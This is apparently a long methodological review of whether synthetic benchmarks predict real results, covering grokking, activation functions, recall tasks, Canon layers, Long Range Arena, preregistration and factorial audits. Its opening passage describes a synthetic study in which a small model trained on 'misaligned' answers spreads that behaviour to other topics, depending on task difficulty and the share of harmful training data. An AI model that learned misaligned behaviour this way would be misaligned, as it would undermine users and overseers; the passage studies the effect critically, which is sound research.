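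The synthetic version uses abstract topics and tasks. The generator takes a random walk through a set of numbered steps, and a small grammar turns each step into a string of symbols. The topic determines which steps can follow one another, and the task determines which steps belong in the answer. In one task, the "aligned" answer is the last step of the walk and the "misaligned" answer is the first, so for the walk 4, 25, 46 they are 46 and 4. The researchers trained a small language model on both kinds of answer, then on only aligned answers, and finally on misaligned answers for a single combination of topic and task. Misalignment again depended more on the task than on the topic.

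Up to this point the dataset had only matched a known pattern. The researchers then varied the share of misaligned answers in the initial training data, which would be very expensive to do with a large model. On the easiest task, this made little difference. On the hardest, raising the share from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled later misalignment on other topics, from about 7% to 15%. Relative to misalignment on the topic used for the bad training, this was a rise from 20% to 37%. These figures imply that misalignment on that topic itself rose only from about 35% to 41%, so most of the increase came from the behaviour spreading more readily to other topics.

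Earlier studies of real language models had found that harmful text in the initial training data can make a model behave worse even after safety training. The dependence on task difficulty is newer, but the paper tests it only on synthetic data. It may not apply to real models, because neither answer in the synthetic task is harmful, and the "misaligned" one is just the answer the model learned to avoid. A safety-trained model may have learned a broader distinction between good and bad conduct, which this dataset cannot represent. Researchers could check the prediction by training several modest-sized language models on real text with different amounts of harmful material, then comparing the spread on tasks the models do well and badly.

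### Do these effects matter in practice?

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) argues that researchers spend too much effort explaining effects that rarely arise in practice. Double descent tends to disappear with ordinary precautions against overfitting, and studies of how language models improve with size generally do not show it. Grokking mostly occurs when a network is trained on a small table of arithmetic or starts with inflated weights, and it looks less sudden when researchers plot loss instead of accuracy. Finding a lottery ticket normally requires training the full network first, so it saves no training time.

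Jeffares and van der Schaar object to lottery tickets and grokking for different reasons. They accept that lottery tickets exist quite generally, but object that nobody has found a practical way to use them. The ImageNet experiments support the first point and slightly weaken the second, because a ticket can show which connections a task needs even if finding it takes a lot of computation. They say that attempts to see the standard form of grokking in realistic settings have failed. The grammar experiment, published a year later, is the best evidence against this claim so far, but the delay it found is short and may have another cause. The re-analysis by Chou and colleagues strengthens their case.

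Their argument is partly true by definition, since they restrict it to "edge cases" that do not appear prominently in practice. Whether a particular effect is an edge case is a factual question, and the answer can change as training methods change. For instance, training a language model many times over on a small set of high-quality examples is closer to the conditions of the original grokking experiment than training it in a single pass over web text.

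Jeffares and van der Schaar think these effects are still worth studying, because extreme cases are useful for testing general theories of how networks learn. They recommend registering predictions before running experiments and preferring explanations that apply beyond the effect itself. Work on grokking has already had some wider benefits by this standard. It led one group to find a numerical fault in softmax, the standard function for turning a network's outputs into probabilities, and to design a more stable replacement. Other researchers found that a network's performance on unfamiliar kinds of input can keep improving after its ordinary test accuracy has levelled off, which is a reason to be careful about stopping training at that point.

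## Do results from synthetic data predict results on real data?

Researchers also use synthetic data to choose between network designs. They test several designs on a small task and expect the one that does best to do well on real photographs or text too.

Greydanus used MNIST-1D to learn an activation function, the curve that each unit applies to the sum of its weighted inputs. The usual choice is ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero. Greydanus had a second small network compute the curve instead. An inner loop trained a classifier on MNIST-1D, and an outer loop adjusted the curve so that the classifier's training loss fell faster. The learned function clearly beat ReLU and other standard choices on MNIST-1D. But in convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, its final test loss ranked in the middle of the functions compared.

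Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, learned activation functions directly on image collections, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. The learned functions hardly improved on ReLU. A search that started from ReLU ended close to GeLU, a widely used smoothed version of ReLU. A search that started from a flat line found wave-like functions that look nothing like ReLU but worked about as well. Whether the learned functions resemble standard ones therefore depends on where the search starts.

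They then kept the images but had the network output the digit as a number, so that a 3 lies between a 2 and a 4, and rounded its answer to the nearest digit. Irregular learned functions were clearly more accurate than ReLU on this task.

Both studies make sense if the best activation function depends on the data and the task. The choice of function affects which rules a network learns easily, so tuning it on MNIST-1D builds in a preference that suits those signals. ReLU is already close to the best available for classifying these images, so a function tuned elsewhere had little chance of beating it. The change of data may not be the whole explanation, though, because Greydanus selected the function for low training loss early in training, not for low final test loss. The function still did well on early training loss with the real images.

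### Recall as a test for language models

Testing designs on small tasks is most appealing for language models, because training a large model to test each design is too expensive. Transformers use attention, which compares each token (a word or part of a word) with all the earlier ones, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length. Gated convolutions, which combine long filters with multiplication, are an alternative that needs less computation.

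Designers of alternatives to attention often tested their models on associative recall. In this task, a model reads pairs such as A 4 B 3 C 6, then sees B and has to answer 3. Gated convolutions matched attention on it, which suggested that they would also match it on real text.

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) found in *Zoology* that results from an older synthetic recall task did not predict how well models recall information in real text. They trained 17 language models on text from the Pile and compared their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each token. Attention models had perplexity up to 2.1 points lower than gated convolution models. On average, 82% of the gap came from tokens that complete a pair already seen in the same text, such as a surname when a person's full name appears again, though these made up only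 6.4% of all tokens. An attention model with 70 million parameters predicted these tokens better than a gated convolution model 20 times its size.

The old task asked one question per sequence, always at the same position, and used a small vocabulary. Real text requires many recalls at varying positions, with thousands of possible tokens. Arora and colleagues therefore built a harder version. For example, after reading A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, the model has to give the number that followed each of A, C, F, E and B. Small attention models with a width of 64 (the number of values that represent each token) solved it at every length up to 512 tokens. Gated convolutions needed a width at least as large as the sequence length to pass 90% accuracy.

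The researchers designed the new task to reflect a gap they had already measured, so reproducing that gap only shows that the task was calibrated correctly. But their explanation led to a new prediction. If recall is the problem, a convolutional model should improve much more from a little attention at tokens that have occurred before than from attention at random tokens. They tested this on real text by adding attention to three layers of a model with about 360 million parameters.

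| | Perplexity on repeated pairs | Overall perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional model | 5.98 | 11.01 |
| With attention at random tokens | 6.17 | 12.94 |
| With attention at repeated tokens | 2.35 | 9.54 |
| With attention at all tokens | 1.95 | 8.59 |
| Transformer | 1.98 | 9.44 |

The prediction held, though the control result was less clear in a model half the size. There, attention at random tokens closed about a third of the gap on repeated pairs, compared with 84% for attention at repeated tokens. With attention at all tokens, the mixed model matched the Transformer on repeated pairs but beat it overall, so it must have had some advantage other than recall.

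### Six tasks and 500 language models

Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, tested whether scores on synthetic tasks could predict the performance of much larger models. Three of their six tasks test forms of recall, and the others involve copying selected tokens, compressing a sequence into a single token and memorising fixed pairs. They scored 21 small designs on these tasks, then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

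Among the gated convolution model Hyena and several improved versions of it, models with higher average scores on the suite had lower perplexity on real text at every computing budget. The improvements included adding some attention layers and splitting layers into specialised parts that switch on only when needed. A smaller comparison based on Mamba, another alternative to the Transformer, gave a similar result. The correlation was noisier between unrelated architectures. The memorisation task had no predictive value, possibly because all the designs scored about the same on it.

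The ranking on real text also depended on how the researchers split the text. When they used single bytes instead of word pieces, the Transformer did worse than all three alternatives they tested. One score per design can't predict both rankings, so the designers of a suite like this need to specify what kind of data its predictions are for.

Poli and colleagues suggest that better evaluation settings might reduce the noise between architectures. That may be true, but if researchers choose the settings because they improve the correlation between synthetic and real results, the settings will have been fitted to the architectures already tested. Researchers would then need to test the correlation on new architectures.

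### Canon layers

Allen-Zhu's work is the most extensive recent attempt to apply design choices from synthetic tasks to large language models. Allen-Zhu built five tasks that cover multi-step reasoning, knowledge and grammar, and left out plain associative recall because even shallow models can solve it. In one task, the model reads a shuffled list of links such as A→C, C→B and B→A, and has to name the item a given number of links after a starting item, without writing out the steps. In this list, B is two links after A.

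These experiments led to Canon layers, which update each token's representation by adding a weighted sum of that representation and those of the three tokens before it. Without them, a Transformer needs attention even to pass information to the next token. On one version of the link task, an ordinary Transformer scored close to zero at four links, while one with Canon layers got more than half the questions right at eight links.

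In real language models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, the benefit was mostly too small to distinguish from random variation. A reader could have concluded that the synthetic result did not transfer. Allen-Zhu then trained models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens of better text. The table compares four of the synthetic findings with both sets of real runs. Its "linear" models are alternatives to the Transformer that need less computation and compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. Gated linear attention (GLA) adds new items to this memory, while Gated DeltaNet also corrects existing ones.

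| Finding on synthetic tasks | 100 billion tokens | 1–2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve Transformers | No clear gain | Gain in all eight comparisons |
| With Canon layers, GLA matches Gated DeltaNet | Similar, but all differences within noise | Within 0.3 points |
| Linear models are worse at retrieving information from a text | Some gap | Clear gap |
| Linear models learn multi-step reasoning more slowly | All models near chance | Nearly all models near chance |

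The gains with Canon layers were modest but consistent, with wins in all eight comparisons. At 8 billion parameters, the average over 13 benchmarks rose from 66.9 to 67.7, and the model needed about 28% fewer tokens to reach the ordinary Transformer's best final score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. If the change made no difference, the chance of eight wins would be 1 in 256, although the runs share data and random seeds and so aren't fully independent. The new models also used a reduced form of position code, so the gains can't be credited to Canon layers alone.

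The tie between GLA and Gated DeltaNet is more surprising. Without the extra Canon layers, GLA was up to 1.1 points behind, which seemed to show the value of correcting the memory, but adding the layers closed the gap. Much of Gated DeltaNet's advantage may therefore come from mixing neighbouring tokens, as the synthetic tasks had suggested. It is less clear whether this was predicted in advance, because Allen-Zhu added the Gated DeltaNet experiments to a later version of the synthetic study, which already mentions early results from the larger runs.

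To test retrieval, Allen-Zhu hid five people's birth years among 500 tokens of unrelated text and asked models for one of them. Transformers were right at least 99.5% of the time, and linear models between 72% and 98%. Two linear models with Canon layers, GLA and Gated DeltaNet, still had higher benchmark averages than the Transformers, so comparing averages alone would not have revealed their weaker retrieval.

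The finding about multi-step reasoning remains untested in real models, because almost all of them scored near chance. Allen-Zhu concludes that synthetic tasks can be better for comparing architectures. They are more sensitive, but that doesn't show that their ranking of architectures holds for real models.

Allen-Zhu designed the layers, the synthetic tasks and the large test, so an independent replication would strengthen the evidence considerably. The code and results are public. Other developers have since added similar short convolutions to two much larger open models, Inkling and Marin. This suggests that they find the convolutions useful, but it is not a controlled comparison.

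### Long Range Arena

A benchmark can also produce large gaps between architectures that mostly disappear under ordinary training. *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) compares versions of the Transformer that need less computation, using six tasks with inputs of about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Some tasks are artificial, such as evaluating nested lists of operations or deciding whether a dashed path connects two points. Others use real film reviews, research papers and photographs, which the model reads one character or pixel at a time. Tay and colleagues left out pretraining, in which a model first learns from unlabelled data, because it could hide differences in inductive bias.

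Even the original ranking depended on which tasks were included. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that BigBird, the overall winner, did not come first on any single task. Without the path task, the ordinary Transformer ranks first overall.

Later designs scored far higher. S4, which carries a running summary of the sequence, averaged 86.1%, compared with 54% for the original Transformer. Many researchers took this as evidence that Transformers are bad at connecting distant parts of an input, even though Transformers pretrained on large text collections were doing well on long documents.

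In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) showed that most of the gap came from how researchers had trained the models. A larger Transformer with a better position encoding reached 74.3% without pretraining. They then pretrained it to fill in hidden tokens in each task's inputs before training it on the labels, which required no extra data.

| | Labels only | Pretrained on the same inputs |
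|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74.3% | 86.2% |
| S4 | 86.1% | 86.8% |

The 12-point gap shrank to about half a point. Pretraining takes extra computation, but Amos and colleagues found that the benefit remained when both methods used the same amount. The averages leave out an even longer path task, for which Amos and colleagues give no Transformer score.

The Transformer improved on the real reviews and photographs as well as on the artificial paths, so artificial data can't be the main reason the benchmark misled people. The benchmark measured what architectures learn from labels alone, but people used the results to judge pretrained models.

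S4's original lead still reflected a real inductive bias. Zimerman and Wolf (2023), in *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers*, narrowed the gap by building a preference for smooth, local patterns into attention without adding trainable weights. A Transformer can therefore get a helpful bias from either its design or the data, though the design matters less when unlabelled data are plentiful.

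### Scaling laws from teacher networks

Synthetic data can also help predict how quickly a network improves as its training set grows. In many experiments the test loss L falls as a power of the number of examples D,

L = k D^(−α),

where a larger α means faster improvement. Two papers by Bahri, Dyer, Kaplan, Lee and Sharma try to derive α from the data's intrinsic dimension d, the number of quantities needed to locate an example among all the likely ones. Photographs of one object turning on a spindle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, for instance, however many pixels they contain.

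Rohin Shah explains the argument in the *Alignment Newsletter*. Halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes about 2^d times as many examples, so the distance shrinks as D^(−1/d). If the network interpolates linearly between training examples, its error is proportional to the square of that distance, or D^(−2/d). A squared-error loss squares this again, giving D^(−4/d), so α should be about 4/d, or more if the data have a helpful structure. At α = 4/d, halving the loss takes twice as many examples when d = 4 and 16 times as many when d = 16.

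Many of the experiments use a random teacher network because it lets the researchers set d exactly. In most cases the measured α was close to 4/d. For GPT language models it was well above 4/d. The theory permits this because 4/d is a lower bound, but it does not explain the gap, and a lower bound is a much easier test to pass than an exact value.

Shah calls the work a solid approach to the problem but warns that it isn't immediately clear whether results from teacher networks apply to real tasks. The experiments on more realistic data are less clean, though he thinks they support the theory. He later withdrew his derivation for a simpler kind of network after a reader found a mistake, but the argument above doesn't depend on that derivation.

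### What the successful transfers have in common

Most successful predictions were about a change to a design, such as adding Canon layers to a Transformer or attention to Hyena. Rankings of unrelated designs transferred less well to real data. This makes sense because two versions of one design usually respond similarly to the training recipe and the type of text, so these influences largely cancel out in a comparison.

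The synthetic tasks in these cases also resembled real use in the relevant ways. The models learned to predict tokens, as language models do, whereas Long Range Arena trained them only to predict labels. Arora and colleagues also identified the particular words in real text that required recall. Nobody had similarly explained why the activation function learned on MNIST-1D should help with photographs.

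In a small image study, one finding from synthetic data carried over to real photographs and another did not. *How many classes do we need to see for novel class discovery?* (Sarkar, Kim and Sun, 2025) trained networks on some classes of simple shapes and then tested how well they could group images from new classes. Networks did better when they had seen more classes and when the new classes lay between familiar ones, for example at an intermediate position in the image. On photographs of birds, seeing more classes still generally helped, but networks no longer did better on in-between classes. The bird experiment was not a close test of that second finding, because new species counted as "in between" if they belonged to the same families as known species, which doesn't necessarily make them look intermediate.

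There are too few of these studies to estimate how often synthetic results transfer, and the published cases probably favour success. Researchers who build a suite of tasks have good reason to report that it works, and Greydanus's account of the mediocre activation function is unusual. When researchers use synthetic scores to decide which new designs to train at full size, as Poli and colleagues did, they can discover that a design does well on the suite and badly on real text, but a design that the suite wrongly rejects may never get a larger test.

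## How can a researcher check that a synthetic benchmark shows something new?

A researcher can combine nine checks into a procedure, since no single check can separate a new finding from a built-in one. Three of the checks have to come before the main experiment, because it is hard to establish afterwards what the researcher already knew or expected.

### Before the first run

Statisticians have a standard way to plan studies that compare methods on simulated data. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2017) calls it ADEMP, which stands for aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures. For a synthetic benchmark, the data-generating mechanism is the generator and its settings, and the methods are the networks. The estimand is the quantity the study tries to measure, such as a CNN's lead over an MLP.

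Morris and colleagues also want researchers to report the Monte Carlo standard error, the uncertainty that comes from running a simulation a limited number of times. On MNIST-1D, a network's accuracy varies by about 2 percentage points between training runs. With three runs of each network, the difference in accuracy between two networks has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Reducing that error to 0.5 points takes 32 runs of each.

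*Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* (Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) turns ADEMP into a template for planning, registering and reporting simulation studies. The template is now one of the preregistration forms in the collection described in the Center for Open Science's *Introducing the Simulation Studies Preregistration Template*. None of the five ADEMP headings covers how the designer arrived at the generator, so the template needs extra entries for a synthetic benchmark.

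A researcher can first list every effect that the designer used to tune the benchmark, including informal reasons such as "the CNN's lead looked too small". This stops anyone from later citing one of those effects as confirmation. The list can't include influences that the designer was unaware of, and most designers of image-like data know the literature on CNNs, which may have influenced their choices without their noticing.

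Second, the designer should hold out some known effects and test for them only after fixing the generator's settings. This can expose a generator that reproduces the effects it was tuned to produce and little else. The test is weak if the held-out effect resembles one used in tuning, or if almost any dataset would show it, as with double descent.

The third step is to register predictions. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes how researchers post their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public site that records the time, then follow the plan as closely as they can and report any departures. Pawel and colleagues recommend preregistering simulations because it lets readers distinguish planned tests from exploration.

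Registration is easier to abuse with synthetic data than in clinical trials. An experiment on MNIST-1D can take a minute, so a researcher could run it first and register the "prediction" afterwards. Registering a safe prediction, such as that a CNN will beat an MLP on the default signals, also doesn't make it informative.

Several machine-learning studies from 2026 show what a useful plan contains. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of language models that exchange messages, predicted a transition at 0.435, give or take 0.03, which is precise enough for a result to contradict it. The researchers saved the prediction in a file with a timestamp and a hash, a code that changes if anyone edits the file. They acknowledge that they kept these records locally and not in a third-party registry. A hash can't show when a file was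 written unless an outsider received the hash at the time.

*The norm, not the labels* (2026), which compares networks that calculate stresses in solid objects, set a rule in advance that a difference between two networks would count only if it exceeded both 10% and twice its standard error. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) set out beforehand what the paper would become if a central test failed. However, its plan listed one figure as confirmatory without specifying a test for it, so the author treats that figure as descriptive.

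### What a full scoreboard looks like

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, registered 42 predictions about how small language models learn and lose grammatical rules. One rule is that a girl's name calls for "she", so a model should continue "Sue cried because" with "she", not "he". In one run on web text, a model followed the rule 94% of the time by step 925 and almost never by step 3,500. Models trained on TinyStories, a synthetic collection of simple stories, kept the rule. Li and Sreedhar proposed that a rule survives if the training text supports it often enough.

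TinyStories and the web text differ in many other ways, so the researchers edited TinyStories itself, changing "she" to "he" after girls' names at several rates. They tested a second rule the same way, changing "an" to "a" before vowels. Accuracy on the second rule fell from 96% to 67% when half the words were changed, 49% when 67% were changed, 29% at 75%, 13% at 90% and 0% at 100%. Adding supporting examples to the web text did not restore the "she" rule.

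Of the 42 predictions, 22 were right, 12 were wrong, and 8 could not be scored because a control or a measurement had failed. Li and Sreedhar had registered a theory of where the boundary between surviving and vanishing rules would lie, and both of its ranking predictions were wrong. They then found that a simpler way of counting the evidence fitted the results better, and disclosed that they had devised it after seeing those results. Without the registration, a reader might have seen only the simpler count, which would have made the theory appear to work.

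Three sets of trained models remain sealed for a later test. They have the same configurations as the earlier models, so they can show whether the results hold for new random starts. They would be a weak test of the new counting method, which needs to be tested on new text or new rules.

### Reporting and sweeping the settings

The fourth check is to report the settings the designer tried and dropped. Readers need to know how many there were to judge how much weight to give a match. The easiest way to provide this record is to save the settings and result of every run automatically. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a study of how evaluation choices reorder models, gives this kind of history for one of its experiments. According to its registration, three training runs came before the plan and ten after. A log of runs still leaves out choices the designer made without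 running anything.

Fifth, the researcher should sweep the settings and report how much of the range shows the effect. "The CNN won at 15 of 16 combinations" is a much stronger statement than "the CNN won at the defaults". But the share depends on the range. A designer who sweeps the maximum shift from 40 to 48 will find the CNN wins almost everywhere, so the researcher should choose the range beforehand and give a reason for it. A sweep also can't cover anything fixed in the code, such as the ten digit templates of MNIST-1D.

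The sweep should also cover random seeds. Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption*, re-examined RealCause, a tool that learns from real data to generate test data with a chosen treatment effect. They first reproduced its published error of 0.17, for a true effect of 4.02. Over 20 random seeds, the average error was 0.38 and the largest was 1.77. Over 100 versions of the source data, the average was 0.95 and the largest was 9.45. The method that looked best with one seed could be among the worst with another.

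### Changing several settings together

Changing one setting at a time can miss interactions. For example, a large shift might hurt an MLP badly when training signals are scarce but hardly at all when they are plentiful. A factorial design varies the settings together. With five settings at two levels each, a full design tests all 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and a fractional design tests a carefully chosen subset.

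*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) applied this idea to image networks. One experiment trained a network to name the shapes in dSprites, a set of images of squares, ellipses and hearts that vary independently in size, orientation and position. Sarkar built two biases into the 30,000 training images. Each shape appeared only in its own third of the horizontal range, so the network could identify it from position alone, and the images covered only 5 of the 40 orientations. The network scored 100% on these images and 49.9% on a balanced test set, where guessing would give 33%.

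To diagnose the failure, Sarkar ran the network on 5,000 other balanced images and recorded its loss (a measure of error) on each. For each factor, the F statistic compares how much the loss varies between the factor's levels with how much it varies within them. Suppose the losses are 1, 2 and 3 at one level and 3, 4 and 5 at the other. The level averages are 2 and 4, and the overall average is 3. The between-level sum of squares is 3 × (2 − 3)² + 3 × (4 − 3)² = 6. Dividing it by the number of levels minus one (2 − 1 = 1) gives 6. Within levels, the squared distances from the level averages add up to 4. Dividing that by the number of images minus the number of levels (6 − 2 = 4) gives 1. F is the ratio of the two results, 6 / 1 = 6. A factor that makes no difference has an F of about 1.

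| Factor | Planted bias | F |
|---|---|---|
| Shape (the correct answer) | – | 219.7 |
| Orientation | Yes | 45.9 |
| Size | No | 5.8 |
| Horizontal position | Yes | 2.1 |
| Vertical position | No | 1.5 |

Sarkar reports that the audit correctly identified both biases. This is convincing for orientation, since the network also lost the most accuracy on orientations missing from training. It is less convincing for horizontal position, because someone who did not already know the answer could not have picked it out from these numbers. All five factors were statistically significant, and size, which had no planted bias, had a larger F than horizontal position. Under Sarkar's own rule, size and vertical position should apparently count as shortcuts too, but Sarkar does not label them as shortcuts in the results.

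F is low for horizontal position because the shortcut is an interaction between shape and position. A network that relied only on position would get squares right only in the left third, ellipses only in the middle and hearts only on the right. In a balanced set, it would be right a third of the time at every position, so its average loss would hardly vary with position. The shortcut would show up clearly only in an analysis of shape and position together. Sarkar accepts that cases with strong interactions may need such an analysis.

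Sarkar then trained the network further on 3,000 images aimed at the two biases, and accuracy rose to 79.0%. Two versions of uniform sampling, which drew the same number of images evenly from all combinations, reached 82.4% and 85.1%. Sarkar treats these as ideal reference points, but anyone with a controllable generator can sample uniformly, so the audit did not improve on the simplest remedy. The audit may still help explain why a network fails. Its recovery of planted biases shows that it can work when the designer knows what to look for, but not that it can find unknown biases. It also can't find biases that involve factors the generator does not control.

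### Why eight runs are too few

Sarkar also proposes a minimal audit with eight runs for five two-level factors, A to E. With low coded as −1 and high as +1, the eight runs cover every combination of A, B and C, while D is set to A × B and E to A × C. This design needs fewer runs than testing every combination of the five factors, but it cannot separate main effects from interactions.

For example, let A be the maximum shift on MNIST-1D, B the noise and D the number of training signals. In the illustrative figures below, the CNN leads by 25 points when shift and noise are both low or both high, and by 15 points otherwise. The number of training signals has no effect. Each row stands for two of the eight runs.

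| Shift (A) | Noise (B) | Training signals (D = A × B) | CNN's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 25 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 15 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 15 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 25 |

The lead is 25 points whenever D is high and 15 whenever it is low, so the analysis would wrongly attribute a 10-point effect to training signals, however many times the experiment was repeated.

Sarkar calls the eight-run design resolution IV, meaning that main effects are clear of two-factor interactions. But *Tables of 2^(k-p) Fractional Factorial Designs* lists it as resolution III, with no clear effects. SAS's software manual *The FACTEX Procedure* states that resolution III designs offer no protection against interactions, and recommends resolution V where resources allow. For five factors, a resolution V design takes 16 runs, which cover every combination of A, B, C and D, with E set to the product of all four.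 This design can separate main effects and two-factor interactions, provided interactions among three or more factors are small. The mistake does not affect Sarkar's results, because the experiments used large balanced sets of images instead of the eight-run design.

### Controls, second generators and reversals

The sixth check is to run negative controls, which test what causes an effect, whereas a sweep shows only where it occurs. A control can mislead if it removes more than the supposed cause, so Ingrosso and Goldt matched the covariance of their Gaussian images to that of the originals. Li and Sreedhar checked for side effects by testing unrelated grammar rules after each edit. At one dose, performance on two of these rules also fell in two of the three models, so they declared the result void, although it would otherwise have counted as a success.

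Seventh, someone should try to reproduce the effect with a generator built in a different way, which can reveal whether the result depends on a quirk of the first generator. Kim and colleagues rebuilt the cue-conflict test and got a different result for adversarial training, which makes networks resistant to tiny misleading changes in a picture. This training appeared to increase networks' preference for shape on the original images but had no significant effect on the new ones. The disagreement alone doesn't show which test is right, and Kim and colleagues had listed "no effect" as the result they expected.

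Two generators can also share an assumption, especially if the same person builds both. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) proposes introducing new methods separately from new generators and collecting the results in one growing benchmark. This would prevent researchers from introducing a method together with data that happen to suit it.

The eighth check is to search for settings that reverse the ranking. Poinsot and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a medical benchmark in which researchers made the simulated treatment effect linear and kept the patients' characteristics the same. This small change substantially reordered the methods. A reversal shows where the original result stops applying, but doesn't make that result false. If the search finds none, a reversal may still exist outside the range searched or under conditions that the generator can't produce. Poinsot and colleagues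 also point out that synthetic data can contain only features that researchers know how to model.

Because of that limitation, the ninth check is to test at least one prediction on real data. These must not be the data used for tuning, as they were in Brogueira and Figueiredo's test of SynthNN. A prediction about an intervention is usually more informative than one about a score, because fewer rival explanations lead to the same prediction. A successful test supports the dataset only for the question the researcher tested.

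### The procedure on MNIST-1D

Weight sharing added little in Neyshabur's CIFAR-10 experiments, possibly because the objects are usually near the centre of the image. If so, weight sharing should matter more when the pattern's position varies, and MNIST-1D could help test this. In the plan below, the levels marked as defaults come from Greydanus, and the other levels and the thresholds are illustrative.

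| Setting | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum shift | 12 | 48 (default) |
| Smoothed noise | 0.10 | 0.25 (default) |
| White noise | 0.02 (default) | 0.10 |
| Shear | 0.25 | 0.75 (default) |
| Training signals | 1,000 | 4,000 (default) |

The plan keeps padding fixed because changing it would also change the width of the digit. In another of Sarkar's experiments, a generator's "style" setting had a hidden effect on the size of objects, and the F for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1.

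The calibration results are the order of the models at the default settings (CNN, then MLP, then logistic regression) and the growth of the CNN's lead over the MLP with larger shifts. The second is included because the README archived by Ecosyste.ms recommends large shifts and padding for studying that lead. Double descent, the local lottery tickets and the effect of shuffling are already known on this dataset, so they go on a separate list and can't serve as new predictions.

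The held-out prediction concerns a locally connected network (LCN), the CNN's counterpart without weight sharing. S is the CNN's accuracy minus the LCN's. The researcher registers that raising the maximum shift from 12 to 48 will increase S by at least 5 points, averaged over the other settings, and by more than raising either kind of noise does. The researcher compares shift with noise because S might grow whenever the task gets harder.

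An increase is likely, since an LCN has to learn each position separately, but it isn't guaranteed. Mori and Weber found that correlated inputs can delay the benefit of weight sharing, and the smoothed noise correlates neighbouring points. If both networks score near 100% at the smaller shift, S can't be large there, so the researcher should check for this in a few pilot runs and report those runs with the discarded settings.

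A design with 16 combinations of settings needs 480 training runs if the CNN, the LCN and an MLP are each trained ten times per combination. At a minute per run, that takes eight hours. If accuracy varies between runs by 2 points, as in the published benchmark, the standard error of each setting's effect on S is about 0.45 points.

For the negative control, the researcher repeats the experiment on shuffled signals, where S should be zero or negative. A positive value would suggest that the CNN benefits from having fewer weights to fit, whatever their arrangement. For the second generator, a colleague replaces the ten templates with random smooth curves and writes new noise code. The researcher can start the search for reversals with short training and strong smoothed noise, since Mori and Weber's results suggest that an LCN is most likely to beat the CNN under those conditions.

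Finally, the researcher puts CIFAR-10 pictures on a larger blank canvas, either always in the centre or at random positions, and trains Neyshabur's deep CNN with and without weight sharing. The registered prediction is that random positions will widen the gap between the two versions of the network by at least 5 points.

| Outcome | Does it count against MNIST-1D? |
|---|---|
| The CNN beats the MLP at the defaults | No, but it adds no support either |
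| S does not grow with the shift | Not directly; it counts against the explanation based on centred objects |
| S grows as much with noise as with the shift | Yes, because the dataset does not separate position from difficulty |
| S is positive on shuffled signals | Yes, because S then measures more than the use of position |
| The growth disappears with the new templates | Yes, because the result depends on the ten original digits |
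| S grows on MNIST-1D, but the gap does not widen on the canvas | Yes, because the dataset is a poor guide to photographs on this question |

If S grows on the signals and the gap also widens on the canvas, results on MNIST-1D will have correctly predicted something about photographs that nobody used to design the dataset. But the canvas is artificial too, and a network may respond to its blank borders. A more demanding test would use uncropped photographs where the object's position varies naturally.
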